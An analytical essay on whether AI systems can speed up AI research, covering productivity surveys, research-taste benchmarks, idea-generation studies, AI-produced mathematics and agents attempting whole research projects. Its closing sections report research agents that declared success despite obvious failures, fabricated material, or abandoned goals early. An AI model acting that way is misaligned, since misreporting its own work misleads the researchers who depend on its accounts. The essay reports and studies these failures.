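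By autumn 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, regarded these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people had answered with little effort, and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR itself estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

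Surveys can also err in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. A key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most skeptical option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

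METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, lists other features of the survey that could have made the model look less capable. Anthropic told the employees it surveyed that their answers were one of the main inputs on whether it could rule out a higher risk level. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but partly because of evidence from outside the report.

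METR also objected that a company cannot rule out a dramatic acceleration just by showing that AI can't do the whole job. If AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, research could still go much faster.

METR recommends that companies wanting better figures ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves. Until they do, the estimate of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey is more believable for early 2026 than Anthropic's fourfold, and it may still be too high. However, the survey covered ordinary technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. Staff at an AI company get better models earlier and have more computing power to run them, so their true uplift may well be larger.

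### Lambert's argument from friction

Uplift figures measure how much a few agents help a person. The feedback loop would eventually involve thousands of agents, and Lambert's case for "lossy self-improvement" rests partly on the claim that friction grows as agents are added.

Amdahl's law illustrates one part of his argument, the diminishing returns from adding agents. Suppose that 5 percent of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, and that agents can share the rest perfectly. Four agents then finish the project 3.5 times as fast as one, 40 agents 13.6 times as fast, and 400 agents 19 times as fast. No number of agents could make it more than 20 times as fast. Real agents would do worse, because they also have to coordinate and because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

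In his Interconnects essay, Lambert also argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error on a test set. But a model with a better score isn't always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He writes that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

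Lambert doesn't think people's control over computing power is a large source of friction by itself. But he thinks it makes a company unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI systems and let them run the whole process alone.

Favaro and Clark give the best reply in the Anthropic essay. They grant that speeding up one part of a process often just moves the bottleneck, but point out that organizations can get better at finding and removing bottlenecks. For example, after code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company introduced an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it merges. A retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. In the example above, cutting the sequential steps from 5 percent of the project to 1 percent would let 400 agents finish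 it 80 times as fast instead of 19 times.

Anthropic also argues that progress could compound even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. People would then spend most of their time choosing those directions, and each could guide far more work than before.

A lot therefore depends on whether the friction stays fixed. Epoch AI's analysis of the feedback loop includes a separate term for how quickly better technology raises the limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel, alongside terms for how hard new ideas are to find and how strongly progress responds to more research effort. Lambert gives good reasons to think such a limit exists, but he doesn't estimate how fast it will rise. Anthropic has shown that it can remove some bottlenecks, but automating code review falls far short of coordinating a thousand agents so that they don't duplicate one another's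 work.

Lambert's argument also gives limited support to skepticism about short timelines. He expects a year or more of rapid progress and a few years of lossy self-improvement, which he thinks could still produce AI able to replace most remote workers.

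## Choosing which experiments to run

When code takes little effort to write, researchers end up with more experiments than they can run. Anthropic reports a rapid increase in new ideas and tools from employees who work with its most capable models, far more than the company can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, and AI researchers call skill at making these choices "research taste".

Taste is mostly a matter of choosing between ideas, which is a separate skill from coming up with them. A team might have 50 proposed changes to its training method and enough compute to test five, so it has to rank them before seeing any results. Then it has to interpret the results, which are often ambiguous. If a change lowers a model's error by 0.3 percent, but two runs of identical code can differ by 0.2 percent, the change may have done nothing. When an idea has failed for two weeks, the team has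 to decide whether to look for a bug or give up.

### What good choices are worth

Suppose two researchers each have enough compute for 30 experiments a year. One in ten of the first researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, compared with one in three of the second's, so the first finds 3 improvements in a year and the second finds 10. To catch up, the first researcher would have to run 100 experiments, which takes 3.3 times as much compute. The extra 70 experiments would cost $70,000 at $1,000 each, a small expense for a large AI company, but $70 million at $1 million each.

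Expensive experiments also make bad luck matter more, because researchers can run fewer of them. If each researcher can afford only five experiments, the first researcher has a 59 percent chance of finding nothing, and the second has a 13 percent chance.

AI coding tools change neither success rate. They make experiments quicker to set up, which helps only if there is compute to run them.

An AI with very good taste, by contrast, could speed up research a great deal. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which a researcher has enough taste to work out the next design from old experiments, without running any new ones.

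### Why taste may be hard to automate

The skeptical reply is that taste comes from experiments. *Research is exploration*, a reader's comment on a timeline forecast, describes taste as rules of thumb that people learn from experiments they have run or read about. These rules become less useful as the field moves on, because new experiments resemble the old ones less and less. An AI that had read every textbook and interviewed every expert would get a one-time boost, but would then need new experimental results like everyone else.

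Results arrive slowly at the scale that matters most. A model learning to code gets feedback almost immediately on whether its program works, but a decision about how to train a leading model may take months to prove right or wrong, and a company makes few such decisions. The blog post *Does AI speed up research?* adds that training environments for research are hard to build because nobody can replay a field's whole history of discoveries inside one.

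Small experiments give faster feedback but can mislead, because an improvement may disappear in a larger model or interfere with another improvement already in use. For example, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic did very well on an AI safety problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also says that more compute and data might not be able to produce a great researcher's judgment, though it considers this unlikely.

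### Claude's suggestions against researchers' decisions

Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on its own researchers' work. In sessions from January to March 2026, the researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments from these sessions when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which saw how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

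Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so neither figure means that Claude has better judgment than they do. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the 64 and 20 percent rates held in general, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestions more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in over two thirds of their decisions.

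The judge is another weakness, because it was told how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess where Claude's untried suggestion would have led. This probably favored Claude in the first set and the researchers in the second. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may be biased toward the kinds of suggestions that Claude models make. The trend is more informative than any single score, since all the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude is getting better at spotting wrong turns, which would be useful to a researcher even if Claude never chose the research direction.

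### Predicting results in advance

Published papers allow a more objective test, because they report which of two methods worked better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea would win on more benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Without fine-tuning, it scored 52 percent.

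Wen and colleagues describe models without this training as no better than random guessing, which is slightly unfair. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so random guessing would score only about 25 percent.

They also recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and had five of them vote on each of 45 difficult pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). If each topic is judged by its best researcher, whom Wen and colleagues identified only afterwards, the score is 27. The sample is too small to establish that the system beats good researchers, and people spent only about nine minutes on each pair. But the results suggest that experts are not very good at this either, so an AI may not need remarkable taste to match them. On 35 unpublished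 ideas, which the model could not have seen in training, the system scored 63.6 percent.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, by Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), reports that small fine-tuned models forecast research success as well as leading models or better. The study took its results from public leaderboards and covered only language tasks. Mule and colleagues have not yet shown that the predictions help anyone choose what to work on.

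The researchers in Wen and colleagues' test agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time, although the majority was right only about half the time. Researchers can therefore agree without being right, which is a problem for tests that use their opinions as the answer key. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, for example, measures how well models predict which AI safety proposals researchers prefer. Researchers agreed with each other 83 percent of the time on the 50 of its 92 pairs where a direct comparison was possible. A model could reach that level by learning which proposals researchers like, whether or not those proposals would work. *TastyBench* has a similar weakness, since it ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations.

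Published papers also leave out many failed ideas. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, avoided this problem by running their own experiments. These produced 2,653 records of changes to how a model trains or runs, and took about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. They then had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each new change would help, first with no records and then with records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

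The records raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Wang and colleagues also had the model pick 3 of 16 candidates and measured the gap between the best of its picks and the best of the 16.

| Setting | Random picks | Claude Opus 5 without records | Claude Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model (thousandths of a bit per byte) | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
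| Pretraining a small diffusion model (thousandths of a bit per byte) | 10.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Teaching a small model math (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning for code (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Making a model run faster (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

Lower numbers are better, and bits per byte measure how badly a model predicts text. Even without records of past experiments, Claude Opus 5 did much better than random in most settings. But in the last setting, a simple statistical method that averages the results of similar past experiments missed by 1.62 tokens per second, a smaller error than Claude's with the same records.

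Experience helped more than extra reasoning. In the small language model setting, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. With records, it was 0.89 even at the lowest effort. Wang and colleagues also tested 13 models in this setting, and the worst model with records did better than the best model without them.

This supports the view that taste comes from experiments but weakens the claim that an AI would need years to acquire it. Claude learned from a few hundred records in its prompt, and from only 34 in the reinforcement learning setting. An AI company has far larger archives, including unpublished failures, and a model can read much more of them than a person can.

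It is less clear how far this experience carries over to new settings. For each of five pretraining settings, using records from the other four raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 overall. Such records can also lead to wrong predictions. Variants of Muon, an optimizer that adjusts a model's parameters during training, had mostly helped elsewhere, so the averaging method predicted that one would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036, because the standard Nanochat setup already used Muon. Claude, without any records, had predicted that it would make Nanochat worse by 0.035.

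These five models have between 100 and 190 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test therefore does not show whether experience with small models helps predict what will work in large ones, where experiments cost the most and records are scarcest. Wang and colleagues also did not have human researchers rank the same candidates.

Better predictions also made less difference over a longer search. Claude chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, each with 16 new candidates. The best improvement it found was 15.8 percent larger with records from the same setting and 11.6 percent larger with records from other settings. With 24 attempts, even a weaker predictor has several chances to find something good.

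### How the AI Futures Project puts a number on taste

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, makes taste central to its forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats automated coding as a way for a company to run experiments faster, and taste as the value it gets from each experiment. A reader who discussed the model with its makers commented that it calculates research effort by multiplying taste by experiment throughput, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the rate of experiments.

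In this model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, which is close to the 3.3-fold gap between the two researchers in the example above. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, and the company's overall taste is the average across the resulting group.

These figures imply that most of the benefit comes only after AI surpasses typical researchers. If an AI with median taste took over from the weaker half of researchers, the company's average would rise by only about 12 percent. If an AI matched the 99.9th percentile and took over from nearly everyone, the average would more than triple. So an AI could choose experiments as well as a typical researcher and still barely speed up research through those choices, though it might help in other ways.

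The model also requires an estimate of how quickly AI taste improves as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project based its estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. This assumes that taste improves at a similar rate, so the estimate would be too high if taste is harder to learn than those skills. The time from an automated coder (an AI that can take over all of a company's coding) to superintelligence is very sensitive to this estimate.

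Other parts of the model have even less evidence behind them. By the project's own account, only some of the parameters are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The project used a survey with 12 responses to check its assumption that taste grows by a similar factor at each step up the human range. The results fit the assumption, but one of the model's makers advised taking them "with a huge grain of salt". Another implication is that AI would reach the taste of a median AI company researcher at about the time it made coding ten times as fast. Kokotajlo checked this and wrote that it sounded about right to him.

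The reader who summarized the model questioned how it extends beyond the human range. If the same pattern continues, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as well as that researcher, and he had no idea whether that was possible. He also suspected that averaging researchers' taste undervalues the best ones, who set the direction for everyone else. The project team agreed that a different way of combining taste would be better but had not had time to add one.

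Tests like those of Wang and colleagues could provide better evidence if researchers of known ability ranked the same candidates that the models rank. That would show how much more progress top researchers get than others from a fixed number of experiments, and where AI falls in that range.

### Whether training or cheap trials could close the gap

Anthropic suggests that taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is loose, because people can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds. Wen and colleagues provide better support, since training on past results raised GPT-4.1's score from 52 to 77 percent. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's score only from 45 to 54 percent, which suggests that more capable models learn taste more easily. But both tests cover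 only choices between ideas that somebody had already described in detail, not the decision to abandon a project.

A company could also make up for mediocre research taste by running many small trials. Suppose it has 100 ideas, ten of which would work at full scale, and a trial uses a hundredth of the compute of a full experiment. If trial results match full-scale results 80 percent of the time, 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones pass. The company then runs 26 full experiments, and 31 percent of them succeed. With trials that together use as much compute as one full experiment, the researcher who was right one time in ten does almost as well as the one who was right one time in three.

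If small trials give the right answer only 60 percent of the time, 6 good ideas and 36 bad ones pass, so just 14 percent of the full experiments succeed. The value of this substitute therefore depends on how often results from small models hold in large ones. AI agents can set up and run the small trials with little human labor, but that doesn't help if the results are misleading. Even when the trials are right 80 percent of the time, 18 of the 26 full experiments fail, so a company whose experiments are expensive would still pay a lot for better taste.

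## New ideas and rare breakthroughs

Some skeptics think that a handful of conceptual advances account for most progress in AI, while ordinary research fills in the details. If so, AI systems could automate ordinary research without affecting the main source of progress. For example, choosing well among 50 proposed experiments does little good if none of them contains an important idea.

Lambert made a version of this argument in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*. He thought improvements to narrow scores were important but did not amount to the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3, or to scale up reinforcement learning until they had o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

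### How unequal past advances have been

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which advances made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed components one at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes, and extrapolated the difference to the much larger training runs of 2023.

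The estimated total gain was 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings of efficiency. The switch to the Transformer accounted for 8.5 of these doublings, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data for 1.9, and all the other advances counted for 1.4. The first two advances produced 88 percent of the doublings, and the Transformer alone produced 72 percent.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, credited the Transformer with only about 20 percent of the gains over nine years, or nearly two years' worth of progress. They fitted a statistical model to 230 published language models instead of running new experiments. The two estimates differ partly because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, according to Gundlach and colleagues, so its share depends on the model size considered. But they trained no model larger than 29 million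 parameters, so their high figure relies on a very long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues also found a total gain of 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times the total that Gundlach and colleagues found. If ordinary improvements made up the whole difference, the share of doublings due to ordinary improvements would rise from 12 to 28 percent.

The skeptics' argument depends heavily on these shares. Suppose AI makes ordinary improvements arrive three times as fast but does not speed up breakthroughs. If ordinary improvements supply 12 percent of the doublings, overall algorithmic progress becomes 1.2 times as fast. At 28 percent, it becomes 1.6 times as fast. At 80 percent, the share they would have if the Transformer were the only breakthrough in Ho and colleagues' estimate, it becomes 2.6 times as fast.

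Some large advances also need less originality than the word "breakthrough" suggests. The better division of compute came from correcting an earlier estimate, which was wrong partly because researchers had tested small models and left some parameters out of their count. An AI that ran careful experiments might well have found that mistake. Lambert describes another useful discovery as luck. His team added a small set of artificial instruction-following examples to a model's training data, and the model also got better at math and reasoning. AI systems that try many more things should make more lucky discoveries like this.

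In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) looked for a general pattern in 6.8 million attempts at various problems, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks. They counted records, meaning attempts that beat every earlier attempt at the same task. Records came in bursts separated by long periods without any. To explain this, they propose a model in which people sometimes start from scratch and sometimes improve one part of the best existing solution.

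If every attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts would raise the expected number of records only from about 5 to about 10. In Yin and Wang's model, the number grows roughly 50-fold, mostly through improvements to existing solutions. Ordinary work can therefore keep producing better results for a long time. But a tally of records counts a tiny refinement the same as the Transformer, so it doesn't show how much of the value comes from breakthroughs.

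The evidence is thin because there have been so few breakthroughs, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. The report adds that if AI needs a major conceptual advance to overcome its current limits, that advance could take many years.

### What a larger search can find

AI systems could propose far more ideas than people do. Whether this would produce more breakthroughs depends on how the value of ideas is distributed.

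If the value of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, a common model for very unequal quantities, the chance that an idea is worth more than x times the minimum is 1/x^α. The higher the exponent α, the faster ideas become rare as their value increases. About one idea in 32 is worth more than ten times the minimum when α is 1.5, compared with one in 1,000 when α is 3.

The best of n ideas is usually near the value that one idea in n exceeds. Setting 1/x^α equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α), so 100 times as many attempts make the best result 100^(1/α) times as valuable. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a more exact derivation for the median best result, which grows at the same rate.

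| Exponent | Share of total value from the best 1% of ideas | Increase in the expected best result from 100 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 22-fold |
| 2 | 10% | 10-fold |
| 3 | 4.6% | 4.6-fold |

The numbers in the two columns match because both come from 100^(1/α). The more value is concentrated in a few ideas, the more a larger search helps. So if rare breakthroughs account for most of the value, AI systems that can try 100 times as many ideas should help a great deal, provided that their ideas are as good as people's.

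If idea quality were normally distributed instead, the best of 100 ideas would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The extra 9,900 ideas would add little, but AI systems would also have no extreme breakthroughs to miss.

A skeptic could reply that AI systems never have the most valuable kind of idea. This would matter even if they missed only a small share of ideas. Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and AI ideas match human ones except that none is worth more than 20 times the minimum. This limit excludes only the best 1.1 percent of ideas, but 100 human ideas would have about a two-thirds chance of including one better than anything the AI could produce in a million attempts.

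The other problem is finding the good ideas, since a company can test only a few. If it picks those few at random, the extra ideas don't help. If it ranks them by an easily computed score, a larger search will also turn up more ideas that score very well but don't work. The derivation in the peer-review paper is about gains in a proxy, a measured score that stands in for real quality.

### AI ideas and researchers' ideas

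Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known comparison of AI and human research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each about better ways of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and another AI model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them. In blind reviews by 79 researchers, the AI ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

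The researchers' ideas were probably not their best. Most came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas, close to their median. The study therefore compared fairly ordinary human ideas with AI ideas that an agent had selected from a large pool.

The agent needed a large pool because it repeated itself. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though its instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas to avoid. If the value of ideas followed a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, the best of 4,000 distinct ideas would be worth about 7.4 times as much as the best of 200. The best AI judge was also poor at sorting the ideas, agreeing with the reviewers' ranking 53.3 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. But the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1 percent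 of the time.

A good proposal may still fail in practice. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from AI.

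| Average score out of 10 | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with so few projects the final difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers had often assumed before the experiments that a method would work, but afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

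This is good evidence that people overrated the AI's proposals, but weak evidence about breakthroughs, because it compares averages. If one AI idea in 1,000 were a breakthrough, a sample of 24 would include one only about 2 percent of the time. The model is also more than two years old, and ideas about prompting take far fewer resources to test than most ideas about training.

Newer models' ideas still seem to cover a narrower range than people's. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine AI models summaries of four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it and asked for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47 to 64 percent of the AI ideas began from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the published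 ideas. The models also proposed merging or unifying existing methods in 23 to 39 percent of cases, against 5 percent for people.

The instructions may have caused some of this difference, since they told the models to look for gaps across the papers supplied. Also, only the human ideas had passed peer review. Ideas can be good even when their range is narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, identified specific obstacles about as well as the published papers did. Still, a system that mostly combines existing methods seems less likely to propose something like the Transformer, and generating more ideas won't help if none of them involve the right approach.

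People also tend to crowd into the same areas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025, treating each noun that had become established in abstracts as an idea. New ideas became more common after AlexNet, the 2012 vision model that started the deep learning era, and again after the Transformer, but each rise was followed by a decline. Attention also narrowed. A measure of how unevenly papers used keywords, where 0 means perfectly even, stayed nearly flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

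Lu and colleagues conclude that a successful approach uses up the variety needed to produce its successor. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and the timing alone does not prove that crowding caused the decline. But if the conclusion is right, AI systems that learn from this literature and tend to recombine its ideas could make the problem worse. A company could instead direct its AI systems toward unpopular approaches, which would be easier than persuading researchers to risk their careers on them.

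### Whether mathematical discoveries show originality

Lambert's essay quotes Patel asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Mathematics offers a test of whether models can make discoveries, because it has many open problems and strict standards for judging solutions.

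In October 2025, OpenAI employees wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the owner of a website about the problems had missed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of the hype around language models, mocked OpenAI for believing its own publicity.

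The results from 2026 are much harder to dismiss. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a 1940s problem about operator algebras. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published results on around 9 percent of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

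About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expected errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that no computer had checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

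Correct results can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). So the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much mathematics has advanced. Even so, Patel's question is now a much weaker objection, because a few sound results on the harder problems would be enough to show that an AI system can make real discoveries.

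The model's share of the originality is less certain. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied taking their work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) adds that the two mathematicians estimated the computing cost at about $15 million.

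On the other hand, the model may have come up with some of the questions itself. Several mathematicians suspected this because some questions were so specialized, or went against what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find worthwhile questions as well as answers, which is closer to what Lambert thinks AI research needs.

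Mathematics is close to ideal for large automated searches because a system can make thousands of attempts and, when proofs are written in Lean, software can reject mistakes using little compute. People still have to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem and decide whether it matters. AI research rarely has a test that is as reliable and takes so little compute. For example, a company can't try thousands of replacements for the Transformer at full scale to find one that works.

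Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics. Si and colleagues mention a 2025 AI system that found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, which accounts for much of the computing in a language model. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI may advance quickly at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, in which case the slower kinds could hold back the feedback loop. The mathematical results make it harder to argue that AI systems cannot have original ideas at all, but they provide much less evidence about whether a company could recognize a good new design for AI models among thousands of bad ones.

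More direct evidence would have to come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. Weighting each advance by the compute it saved would be even better, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth about six times as many doublings as all the ordinary improvements they counted.

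## What AI agents achieve on whole research projects

An AI system that writes good code, ranks experiments well and occasionally has an original idea may still be unable to take a project from a question to an answer. A project needs all of these skills in turn, and one bad decision early on can make the later work worthless. Researchers have therefore begun to give AI agents whole projects, with days to work and thousands of dollars to spend. Agents have done best when the project comes with a score to improve, and have so far done poorly when they have to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like.

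### Projects with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) came closest to imitating a researcher's job. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up online. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

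R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that each had six days, $3,000 for running Claude Opus 4.8, credits for computing time and open access to the web. The agents read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset two papers with no human help. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and the choice of methods "bizarre". A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave similar results.

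The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. They write in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but tested them on poor or artificial data and quickly dropped them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both still had money left, having spent only $1,130 and $1,235. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

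The agents could detect that their work was weak but could not work out how to fix it. They could get drafts reviewed by a subagent and by outside tools, and these reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to whichever tool was most lenient.

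Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail at this kind of work. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. But reviewer bias can't explain why an agent abandoned its best idea on the first day and left more than half its budget unspent.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reported similar trouble some months earlier. Six agents, each responsible for a stage of research, attempted four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were building the experiment or evaluating its results. The fourth produced a paper that human and AI reviewers accepted for Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required an AI system as first author.

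Trehan and Chopra found that their agents fell back on whatever was common in their training data, drifted from the plan when it became hard to carry out, and lost track of earlier work during long tasks. The agents also declared success despite obvious failures. The Opus 4.8 agents seem to have been too cautious instead. Africa complained that they hedged their papers so heavily that he often couldn't tell what they had done.

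*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) provides a much larger collection of failures, drawn from 100 research tasks in seven fields. Eight systems, each a model paired with software that lets it use tools, attempted every task, for 800 runs in all. An AI agent labeled what went wrong in each run, and human experts checked its labels for 50 runs. The resulting list has 45 kinds of failure. All eight systems shared the main ones, so they are unlikely to be quirks of a single model. But some systems fabricated things much more often than others, so developers can probably reduce fabrication without waiting for a general advance in AI.

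The most favorable result on open questions comes from an experiment in which almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories did research for twelve weeks on alphaXiv, a site for sharing and discussing papers. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that the agents produced 936 studies between August and November 2026, repeated one another's calculations and publicly withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers.

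Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with recent human preprints without knowing which were which.

| Average score out of 10 | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
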